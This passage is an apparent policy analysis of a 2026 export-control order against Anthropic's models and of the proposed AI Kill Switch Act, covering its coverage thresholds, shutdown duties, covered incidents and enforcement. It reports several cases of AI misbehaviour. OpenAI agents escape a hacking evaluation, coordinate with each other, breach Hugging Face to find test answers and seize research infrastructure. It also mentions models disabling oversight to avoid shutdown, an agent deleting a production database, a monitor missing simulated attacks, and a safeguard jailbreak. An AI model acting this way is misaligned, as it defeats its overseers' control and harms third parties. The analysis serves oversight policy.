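Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. At launch the safeguards had affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and the company did not give a new figure. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that defenders do routine coding and debugging all day, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5. They now get a weaker model for some of this work, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models.

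### Whether the filter could have come first

The new classifier is a capability restriction that extended one Fable 5 had carried since its release. The episode therefore ended with a stronger version of a measure that was already in place when the government ordered the ban.

According to Fortune, the government demanded on June 12 that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models. But nobody can responsibly train and test a classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice Anthropic could only withdraw the models or defy the government. The company bears more of the blame if, as Sacks says, it simply refused to make a repair. But if the ultimatum came without warning, as the company's sources say, it never had a realistic chance to offer one.

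Anthropic could perhaps have added a cruder filter within hours. It already sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it had not yet built a more precise filter for those subjects. Doing the same for anything resembling security work would have annoyed many programmers, since even the finished classifier catches some routine coding. But they would still have had Opus 4.8 for the requests the filter blocked and Fable 5 for everything else.

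Whether that would have been enough depends on which account of the danger is right. If the jailbreak exposed abilities that no other model offered, Anthropic was in much the same position as Company C in O'Brien and colleagues' second scenario. A short suspension of Fable 5 followed by a better filter would then have been sensible, and that is roughly what happened. On Anthropic's evidence, the danger was much smaller, and the company could have left the model running while it trained the classifier.

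Export law made it difficult to order the milder course. Commerce could require a license for foreign access, but the provisions it cited don't obviously let it tell a company to retrain a filter. It could get that result only by imposing a ban and then negotiating over what would end it. An official with the power to order a capability restriction could have given Anthropic a few days to install one and kept suspension as a fallback. Someone would first have had to check how much the jailbreak added to what other models could already do. Anthropic took about two weeks to publish a full comparison, but it said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could match what Fable 5 had done. Government testers could probably have checked that claim by the end of the weekend.

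## The AI Kill Switch Act: what developers would have to be able to do

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, argued that Washington had improvised the June 2026 order with a trade tool that left it no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23 to fill that gap.

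The Act would require large AI companies to keep a working means of stopping their systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a company to act after certain serious incidents. The secretary would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps defend computer networks and infrastructure. CISA would write most of the detailed rules. Several public accounts of the Act describe details as settled when the bill leaves them for CISA to decide. As of early December 2026, the bill is still in committee.

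The sponsors presented the Act as a response to both the June order and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the posted draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The timing may explain why the bill doesn't fit the breach well. The breach began in a test involving a model that OpenAI had not released, while the Act mainly covers systems that companies sell.

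### Who the Act would cover

In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a company has to meet three conditions before the Act applies to it:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or operates a product that incorporates such a system.
- It makes the system available to others through a software interface, a hosted service or something similar.
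- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

The first condition uses the market price of cloud computing in the United States, so a company could not avoid it by owning its chips or buying cheap electricity. This bill uses only the price, whereas SB 1047 also counted computing operations. As computing gets cheaper, it will take more of it to reach $100 million, unless CISA changes the threshold. The bill refers to computing power used to "develop" the system, which might include experiments and abandoned training runs, although Broadband Breakfast describes the $100 million as the cost of training.

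The Act would apply to companies that operate a system, whether or not they developed it, although Lieu's office calls them "covered developers." For example, a company that sells a coding assistant built on OpenAI's model could qualify. It could cut off its own customers, but it could not shut down the model, which runs on OpenAI's servers. The bill does not specify how the two companies would divide the duty.

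The revenue condition may cause more trouble, because it is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If every model counts as a separate system, Anthropic would have no duty for Fable 5 until January 2027 at the earliest, and developers often replace a model within a year.

The Act can also be read more broadly, because the revenue condition is part of the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing. A company that qualifies through an older model might therefore have to be able to stop all of its expensive systems, including unreleased ones. Broadband Breakfast takes the narrower view that covered systems are those offered to third parties. The broader reading would make the Act far more useful, and CISA could probably adopt it by rule.

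The Act exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Hardly any of them would have $500 million in revenue from such a system, so the exemption mainly stops CISA from bringing them under the Act later.

Open-weight models are mostly outside the Act, though the bill does not exclude them by name. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) reproduces a CNBC report in which Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect them. That is true of the copies people download, but a company that earned $500 million by hosting an open-weight model for paying customers would seem to meet all three conditions, and would then have to be able to stop its own service.

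CISA would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance cyber or weapons capabilities, what the systems can do, and how companies distribute model weights. The bill sets no limit on how far CISA could raise or lower the thresholds. Since the first update is due at the same time as the first rules on shutdown, the $100 million and $500 million figures might never take effect in their original form.

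The bill lists the security incidents it covers, and the yearly power to redefine terms does not extend to them, but Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which incidents are covered.

### Whether computing power and revenue indicate danger

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that revenue and computing power are poor proxies for how dangerous a rogue agent would be. This seems right about revenue and partly right about computing power.

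Computing power is related to capability, since the most capable models have generally been among the most expensive to train. The connection weakens over time because developers find cheaper ways to reach the same capability. In tests after the June order, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. A threshold that covers only the most expensive systems will therefore miss some cheaper systems that can do the same damage in a particular field.

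Revenue mostly reflects how much people use a system, so it is relevant to harms that grow with use and to how disruptive a badly planned shutdown would be. It has little to do with what one person could learn from a single answer. A new company could release a very capable agent and have no duty for at least its first calendar year. A company that used its best model internally and sold nothing would have no duty at all, however capable the model was.

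Lieu would handle this kind of problem by letting an agency adjust the details. On December 1 he said that Congress should set broad standards and leave agencies to carry them out, because specific requirements in a statute may need revisiting as the technology changes, Saxena reports. The CyberScoop article also objects that CISA would have too much discretion over what counts as frontier AI risk. Its two complaints are in tension, since that discretion would let CISA correct a crude threshold.

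Congress could address both complaints by writing a test of dangerous capabilities into the statute, but it would need agreed ways to measure them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, has not finished its security standards for agents, according to the same article. A simpler fix would be to drop the revenue condition. SB 1047 had none, and a company that can spend $100 million on computing power can presumably afford a way to shut down the resulting model.

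### The four abilities that the rules must require

The Act would direct the secretary to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary has identified as risky;
- shut down the system.

Ending users' access is narrower than stopping inference, because the company's own staff and agents could keep using the model. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were running inside the company, cutting off its customers would not have stopped them. The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The term might also cover turning off the surrounding tools and servers, but CISA would have to decide that.

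Suspending a pattern of use is probably the most demanding of these abilities. Unlike blocking a known account, which is routine, it requires a company to recognize similar behavior across many accounts, for example when criminals divide the work of building one attack tool among dozens of users. The risk can be of a covered incident, such as a system resisting a shutdown, or merely of someone breaking the law or the company's terms of service, so it does not have to be catastrophic.

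Even the Act's minimum rules would require a more precise emergency response than SB 1047, which provided only for a full shutdown. But they would not have prevented the worldwide outage in June, because the Act would not require companies to know their users' nationalities.

### Milder measures that the secretary need only consider

The bill separately lists the measures in its graduated framework, which include throttling, capability restriction, suspension, shutdown, and moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. Throttling could limit inference speed, users' access or the computing power assigned to the system. The framework would take effect on evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, and its measures would be "calibrated to the severity and immediacy of such risk."

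But the secretary "shall consider" requiring this framework, and may decide against it. A court could overturn a rule if CISA had ignored something Congress told it to consider, but probably wouldn't do so on those grounds if CISA had weighed the milder measures and given sensible reasons for leaving them out.

| Ability | Would the rules have to include it? |
|---|---|
| Stop inference | Yes |
| End users' access | Yes |
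| Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use | Yes |
| Shut down the system | Yes |
| Throttle speed, access or computing power | No, only consider it |
| Disable or restrict one capability | No, only consider it |
| Suspend the whole system | No, only consider it |
| Move dependent operations to a backup or earlier version | No, only consider it |

The important omissions are throttling, capability restriction and rollback. Omitting suspension of the whole system matters least, since a company that can end everyone's access and later restore it can already do much the same thing.

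Public accounts often omit this distinction. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced that the Act would require companies to be able to throttle their systems. The same claim appears in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article reproduced by his office. Lieu also describes the response as graduated by design, with a shutdown only as a last resort. The sponsors may expect CISA to use the Act that way, but rules containing only the four compulsory abilities would satisfy it.

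Microsoft dealt with Bing's long conversations by throttling, and OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one. Both measures left most users with a working service. If CISA's rules didn't require companies to be able to take such measures, a company could lawfully lack both capabilities. The secretary could still order a proportionate response after an incident, but the company might not have one ready.

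The developer also controls only part of what the wording on backups concerns, which is "an operation dependent on" the AI system, such as a hospital's scheduling. The developer can keep an earlier model ready, with enough servers to run it, but cannot build the hospital's backup or train hospital staff to work by hand. The Act would give CISA no power over the hospital. O'Brien and colleagues proposed dealing with this through contracts. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill does not specify what CISA should do about that risk.

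The drafters may have wanted flexibility because some measures will not suit some systems. They could have kept it by requiring all the milder abilities and letting CISA waive any that a company shows to be infeasible.

### Binding rules before technical standards

CISA would have 90 days from enactment to issue the binding rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system. Companies could therefore have to maintain a shutdown capability for about three months before the government published the standards.

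CISA could publish the standards early, since both dates are deadlines, but it is more likely to be late with the rules. Federal agencies usually publish a draft and invite public comments before they finalize a rule, which often takes much longer than 90 days. CISA would also have to decide in those 90 days whom the Act covers, what "shut down" means and whether to require the graduated measures. If rushed, it would have a strong incentive to copy the four compulsory abilities from the statute and leave the rest for the following year's update.

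The bill sets no date by which companies must comply once the rules exist, so CISA could allow them time to build the controls. Reversing the order of the deadlines, or making both 180 days, would have few drawbacks and would probably produce better rules.

### What a company would have to build and prove

For a large developer, complying with the minimum rules would mostly mean organizing controls it already has. In June, Anthropic disabled two models for every customer in one evening, though no law had required it to prepare. But a powerful model runs on many machines at once and, as Axios points out, has no single off switch. A company would need an up-to-date record of where its models run, agreements with the cloud companies that host them, and staff with the authority to act at any hour. An emergency order would also require it to notify users where practicable and to preserve the weights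 and operating records, so it would need a way to stop a system without destroying evidence.

The bill does not clearly limit the duty to copies that the company controls. It refers to the technology "of such covered entity," a phrase that probably excludes a stolen copy on a criminal's computer. California's lawmakers rewrote SB 1047 to settle this question, and Congress could do the same in a few words.

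The bill doesn't require a company to test its shutdown capability. It also sets no maximum time for a shutdown and requires no independent audit before an order. CISA would have to verify compliance only after an order, using audits, operating data or inspections. At other times it could subpoena documents and open an investigation, so it might ask for a demonstration, but it wouldn't have to. CISA might also add a testing requirement to its rules, though a company could challenge this as going beyond the statute. On CNBC, Lieu compared the Act to crash testing for cars. The comparison makes the bill sound stricter than it is, because carmakers run crash tests before anyone has an accident, while the bill requires no test before an emergency.

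The bill's grace period for repairs could affect how often companies test voluntarily. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of its discovery. A company could therefore run a drill, find a broken control and repair it in that time without risking a penalty of up to $2 million a day. A company that never runs a drill may never discover the defect, so the 30 days would not begin. The bill does not specify whether discovery by CISA would start the 30 days.

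Outsiders would have little chance of checking either. Under the bill, federal, state and local open-records laws would not apply to non-public information that companies submit to the department. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed description of the controls would help an attacker, but CISA could publish whether each company passed a test.

A shutdown capability is also of limited use if nobody notices the danger. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but the bill would not require them to look for one. Axios reports that OpenAI overhauled its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security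 team more than a day before the breach.

In Anthropic's published results, however, its monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks specially, so the monitor may do better against ordinary misbehavior. But a company could meet every requirement in the bill and still learn of an incident too late to stop it.

### Whether a mandated switch would be a security weakness

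The CyberScoop article mainly objects that a kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will find. It compares the Act with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. The article concedes that the comparison has limits, because Clipper threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of AI systems. An attacker who took control of the switch might take down a model that banks, power grids and water systems relied on.

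A more important difference is that under the Act, the company would keep the controls and carry out the government's order, and CISA would not get a key or a remote control. Clipper would have given the government its own way into people's communications. The bill requires only that a company maintain a technical capability, although Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes an effort to make companies "embed" a switch in their AI systems. The capability can consist of account checks and server controls outside the model. Every company that hosts a model already has some of these, and an intruder with administrator access could misuse them today.

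In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze published details of a flaw in the Clipper chip that let people use its encryption while blocking the government's access. A mandated shutdown capability could also fail at its purpose if nobody tests it.

The security objection is stronger if companies respond to the law by replacing many slow controls with one fast one. A disgruntled employee, or someone with stolen credentials or a convincing forgery of a government order, might then be able to stop an entire service. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would reduce this risk but make the shutdown slower. The bill contains no security requirements for the controls. CISA's voluntary standards are the obvious place for them, but might arrive after companies had built their systems. A tested fallback would limit the damage from a malicious or mistaken shutdown, which is another reason to make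 the optional measures compulsory.

The Washington Examiner article describes a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it, and calls such scenarios good science fiction and bad policy. The scenario is still useful for checking the design of a shutdown capability, because controls that depend on passwords the model can reach may fail when the company most needs them. Separate control over the network or the power supply would be much safer, but the Act would not require it.

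CyberScoop's article also warns that foreign governments will avoid American agents if companies must be able to switch them off. But any hosted service can be switched off, and the June order had already shown foreign customers what Washington could do. Requiring a switch probably adds little to their concern, which is mostly about when the government may order its use.

### Supporters and the 86% poll

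Supporters argue that an off switch is normal for powerful machines. Lieu cites factories, subways and power grids, as well as the federal agencies that order recalls of food, toys and cars. Recalls are more like the government's power to issue orders than the duty to build a switch. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues more specifically for the duty, saying that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also support the Act.

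Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argues that shutdown controls help companies commercially, because customers will trust AI agents with more important work if someone can stop them. This is plausible, but it also gives companies a reason to build the controls without a law. The Act would matter most for companies that would not lose customers by neglecting the controls.

Lieu and his office also cite a poll in which 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The poll, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, just before the export-control order and about six weeks before the bill. Overall, 6% of respondents disagreed. Support was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans.

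The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu described this as support for requiring "this exact kind" of capability, which overstates the result. The question named no mechanism and did not ask respondents to weigh an off switch against its costs or its risks to essential services. Few people would object to an off switch in the abstract. In the same survey, eight questions about federal oversight, most of which offered a lighter alternative, drew between 59% and 78% support. Those figures are still large majorities, and they are probably a better guide to how a detailed shutdown law would fare.

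The pollster, the AI Policy Institute, also has a position in the debate, and TIME describes it as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI. In the institute's *New Polling*, Beall refers to its surveys as "our polling," which suggests a close tie to an organization that supports the bill. The institute's views may have shaped the questions, but they are unlikely to account for an 80-point margin.

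### The bill's prospects

The bill is popular but still in committee, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. On November 9 Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Nine days later House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. If the bill lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new House, where Democrats will have the majority and Lieu expects more hearings and votes on AI.

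The bill may have a harder time in the Senate. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent to advance a separate shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, as Bolt reports in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026). A single senator can block such a request, so the episode does not show how a majority would vote. But senators of both parties told reporters that month that no AI legislation was about to move, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

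Lieu also plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. It would set federal standards that states could strengthen, and it could include the testing requirement that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks.

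## The AI Kill Switch Act: when the government could order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or stop an AI system, but only after a "covered incident." The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds of incident. These describe a model misbehaving on its own much better than they describe people misusing a model, and they probably cover neither of the two events that the sponsors cite as reasons for the bill.

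### The four covered incidents

| Covered incident | Must it cause harm? | Example that would probably qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | No | An agent restarts itself after staff turn it off |
| Unintended conduct | Yes, at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | A model that helps run a power grid causes a deadly blackout |
| Concealment | No | An agent deletes records that a monitor would have read |
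| Loss of control | No | A model gains unauthorized access to its own weights |

The first kind is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a system. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight to avoid a shutdown. The bill doesn't specify who or what has to interfere, so an employee or a hacker who blocks the instruction might count as well as the model. But someone must have given the instruction, so a company's failure to try to stop a dangerous model wouldn't count.

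Unintended conduct is the only kind that must cause a minimum level of harm, and it may be the hardest to establish quickly. Investigators could need weeks to decide whether a model caused a death or how much economic damage a failure did. The bill doesn't explain how to calculate that damage, such as whether to include lost sales at companies that relied on a failed network. It also doesn't specify whether many small harms count together toward the minimum. If a model gave fatal medical advice to a dozen people in separate conversations, lawyers could dispute whether this was one occurrence or twelve.

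This category is also hard to apply to crimes committed with a model. Suppose someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers and ten patients die. The model's conduct was arguably unintended, because the developer did not intend it to help. But the secretary would also have to conclude that the model's conduct caused the deaths, and the company could argue that the criminal caused them.

Concealment means that a system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Hidden actions are the easiest to prove, because they often leave traces elsewhere. Researchers would most likely discover a hidden capability by testing the model, but the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing," where red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. Hidden intentions are the hardest to prove, because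 people would have to agree on what the model was trying to do.

In a loss-of-control scenario, a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are defying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

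The definition depends on goals, but agents often go wrong in how they pursue a goal they were given. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a problem with login credentials. The company presumably wanted the problem fixed, so the definition, read literally, might not cover the deletion. But most of the bill's examples concern methods, so CISA could reasonably read the definition more broadly.

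Under a broad reading, a coding agent that edits a settings file it was told to leave alone has changed an operational rule without permission. This probably happens often, and because the definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm, a company might have to report thousands of trivial cases, each within 15 days of learning about it. CISA would need to decide how serious a case must be to require a report, and the bill gives it little guidance.

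Some serious dangers are missing from the list. It covers a model gaining access to its own weights, but not a thief stealing them. It also omits a user getting a model to design a pathogen, at least until people die. O'Brien and colleagues would have restricted a model to approved users as soon as the developer had evidence of such a design. Chaudhry supported the Act partly because frontier models may soon give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons, but the government could not use the Act to stop a model that had just begun giving that help.

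### Acting on an incident or on a risk

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred." The bill's graduated framework applies on evidence of "a credible risk" of an incident, but it concerns the capabilities companies might be required to have. It doesn't let the secretary order anything because of a risk.

Supporters often describe the power more broadly. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the sponsors' announcement that the government could act when a deployed system posed a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Lieu wrote that the secretary could slow or shut down a model that "poses a catastrophic risk."

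An agent that disables its monitor has already caused a covered incident, so the secretary could act before it hurt anyone. But if engineers discover that a model controlling a water system is likely to make a deadly mistake, the secretary would have to wait for the mistake, unless the model had also tried to hide something or escape control.

The bill comes closest to requiring action on a risk in its rules on suspending users. A company must be able to suspend an account or pattern of use that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, but the bill does not clearly require the company to suspend it.

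Requiring a past event makes sense because officials can usually prove that something happened more easily than they can prove that it might. A power to act on any credible risk would also be easy to abuse, since almost any new way around a model's safeguards creates some risk. Congress could reduce the problem by allowing mild, short restrictions when there is evidence of a credible risk and keeping full shutdowns for incidents that have already happened.

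### From determination to compliance

| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Secretary decides whether to issue an order | None |
| Company preserves records, notifies users and confirms compliance | As soon as practicable |
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; silence counts as refusal |
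| Company asks a court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
| Secretary reports to Congress | None |
| Order ends | None |

The secretary would act through CISA's director after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom could veto an order. Consultation might still expose a weak case, particularly if the intelligence agencies doubted the evidence. The bill sets no standard of proof for the secretary's decision, and it doesn't require the secretary to hear from the company first or give it written reasons.

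Any action the secretary orders must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident." The secretary could order a company to use any of the four abilities it would have to maintain, from suspending one account to shutting the system down, and the wording also allows milder measures. Lieu describes the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." His description is stricter than the bill, because a shutdown could be proportionate even if a narrower measure might also have worked. A court would probably give the secretary considerable latitude in an emergency.

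CISA must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but the provision on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement. If a hospital depended on the model, the secretary could take that into account when deciding what was proportionate. Adding one sentence that explicitly required the secretary to consider such disruption would make it less likely that a hospital was overlooked.

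The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them. The bill does not require advance warning, so the notice might arrive after the model had stopped. Even a late notice would help, because a hospital technician who learns that the government ordered the outage would know to switch to a fallback system instead of expecting service to return in a few minutes.

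Once the company confirmed that it had complied, CISA would have to check. A company that never confirmed compliance would not trigger this mandatory check, but CISA could still investigate it, and the attorney general could ask a federal district court to enforce the order.

The secretary would then report to Congress on the incident, the decision, the measures ordered and the company involved. The bill doesn't require the secretary to publish any of this. It also sets no test for lifting an order, so a company could fix the fault and still not know what evidence would persuade the secretary to let it restore the model, much as Anthropic had no published test to meet in June 2026.

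### Petitions, courts and fines

A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the same secretary to reconsider it, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically.

This rule helps the company by preventing officials from keeping its request pending for months. But the secretary could refuse the request by not responding, without explaining why, even when the company has produced new evidence. The company and the court would then know little about why the evidence was not enough.

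The company could also challenge the order in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days, apparently without petitioning the secretary first. Federal courts can generally pause an agency's action while they review it, and the bill does not remove that power. Judges may hesitate to use it when much of the evidence is secret and the government claims that lives are at risk, and the bill sets no deadline for their decision.

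Only the company that received the order can use these routes. Customers who lost access to the model would need another legal basis to challenge the order, as Legion LegalTech did when it sued over the June export-control order.

The secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The secretary would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either fine. In setting the amount, the secretary would consider how serious the violation was, the company's past conduct, its good-faith efforts to comply and whether it reported the violation itself.

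At the maximum rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from the system would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days. A much larger company could afford to resist for longer. If it defied an order for the seven days a petition might take, the maximum fine would be $140 million, which could be less than it expected to lose by shutting down.

The bill's 30-day grace period for repairing technical defects creates a bigger gap, because it applies to the whole Act, including emergency orders. A company might receive a shutdown order, find that its controls do not work and have up to 30 days to repair them without a fine. Thirty days is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but much too long in an emergency. Congress could exclude emergency orders from the grace period.

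### The break-in at Hugging Face

The sponsors' first example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability, with safeguards reduced so that the results would show the full extent of it. OpenAI (2026) said that the models were running in an isolated environment without direct internet access. They got out and searched for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

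Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company offered to customers, played a smaller part. Many agents were stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Although they were supposed to work separately, they found ways to communicate and shared what they learned.

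The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, but they had obtained some private data.

After the agents were shut out of Hugging Face, the models kept running at OpenAI, where agents gained control of part of the company's research infrastructure. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on July 21. OpenAI then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. The company said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products.

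Hugging Face's investigators first tried Anthropic's Claude models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because the records they wanted to analyze contained attack commands. They then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. An emergency order that disabled cybersecurity work in a leading model could create the same problem for many victims at once, so the secretary would need to consider who was using the model for defense.

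### Whether the Act would have covered the break-in

Loss of control fits best because the models got around restrictions without permission, which matches one of the bill's examples. Nobody has reported any deaths or damage close to $100 million, and OpenAI's account does not describe a model blocking a shutdown instruction. Concealment is possible but harder to establish, partly because the monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

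Sources disagree about how far the models acted on their own. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, described the models as going rogue. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* objects that people had trained the models to find security weaknesses, set them a hacking test and removed some of their safeguards. On that view, the models were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun gathering access and information for the group. Their behavior probably meets even a strict definition of loss of control.

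The exclusion for testing is a larger obstacle. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the Act would not cover the episode because it happened during a deliberate evaluation. Broadband Breakfast points to the same exclusion.

That is the most natural reading, but the secretary could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents left the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment," and Hugging Face's servers were not part of any environment that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI could answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing," a term it does not define, and that the evaluation was still running when the agents broke in.

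Some exclusion for testing makes sense. Developers provoke bad behavior on purpose to learn about it, and they might do this less if they had to report every result to the government and any result could lead to a shutdown order. That reason doesn't apply when a model leaves the test environment and attacks someone else. Congress could narrow the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

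The third-party access requirement is a separate problem, because the research model was never offered to third parties. The Act would cover that model only on the broader reading, under which a company that qualifies through one model is responsible for all its expensive models. On the narrower reading, only GPT-5.6 Sol could bring the incident under the Act, and it might be too recent to meet the revenue requirement.

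This problem is common in AI law. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that frontier AI regulations enacted or proposed in 2025 varied widely in whether they covered systems that companies use internally. Some applied only to systems offered outside the company. Others exempted research and development so broadly that it was unclear where research ended and everyday internal use began.

The government may most need the power to order a shutdown when a company is using a model internally. When OpenAI later ran the same test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, so a model can be much more dangerous inside the company than in the version people buy. Rep. Ted Lieu seems to have had finished products in mind, since he described the Act as applying "after you complete your model" in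 a CNBC interview that his office reproduced. According to the same report, Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked other companies during security tests, so the testing exclusion could matter for those cases too.

Even if the Act had clearly applied, an order would have done little to contain the break-in. Until July 20 nobody knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, so the secretary would not have known which company to order. By then OpenAI had already begun stopping the runs. An order could have made OpenAI preserve its records and keep the research model offline, but OpenAI kept the model offline without an order.

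A reporting duty might have helped more. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission while the company was training new research models, which is not obviously "structured testing." If this had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about mid-June, roughly a month before the break-in. However, the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the earlier signs were, and testing resumed after repairs. The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company becoming aware of an incident, and a junior engineer's observation could easily go unreported.

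### Which incident had occurred in June

The sponsors' second example is the June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. They claim in their announcement that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents," but it is hard to identify a covered incident involving Anthropic's models.

Nobody has reported that either model interfered with a shutdown instruction, and Anthropic disabled both in one evening. There is also no public report of deaths or major economic damage. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Concealment does not apply either, because the government's stated concern was that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

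An official who wanted to use the Act would probably argue that this was a loss of control, because Fable 5 had done something Anthropic tried to prevent, for a user whose goal Anthropic had not intended. But the model was following a person's request. If that counts as loss of control, so does almost every successful jailbreak, and Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to some jailbreaks. The secretary could then find grounds to shut down any leading model.

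The testing exclusion might block this argument too. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by probing Fable 5's safeguards, and that work closely resembles red-teaming as the bill defines it. The exclusion would apply only if the work met the whole definition, including the requirement of a controlled environment, or counted as other structured testing. If it applied, the secretary would need evidence that someone had used the technique outside a test.

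Even if a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, as was reportedly suspected, there would have been no covered incident unless the group's use had caused enough harm or the model had escaped control. An intruder using a model is a serious security problem, but the bill's four categories concern what the system does, or interference with stopping it.

The Act would therefore probably not have let the government order either model offline on June 12. On the public evidence, that might have been a good result, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. But it does not match what the sponsors say they want. Their announcement refers to future cases in which a deployed model "has insufficient guardrails," and the Act's list of covered incidents does not include weak safeguards.

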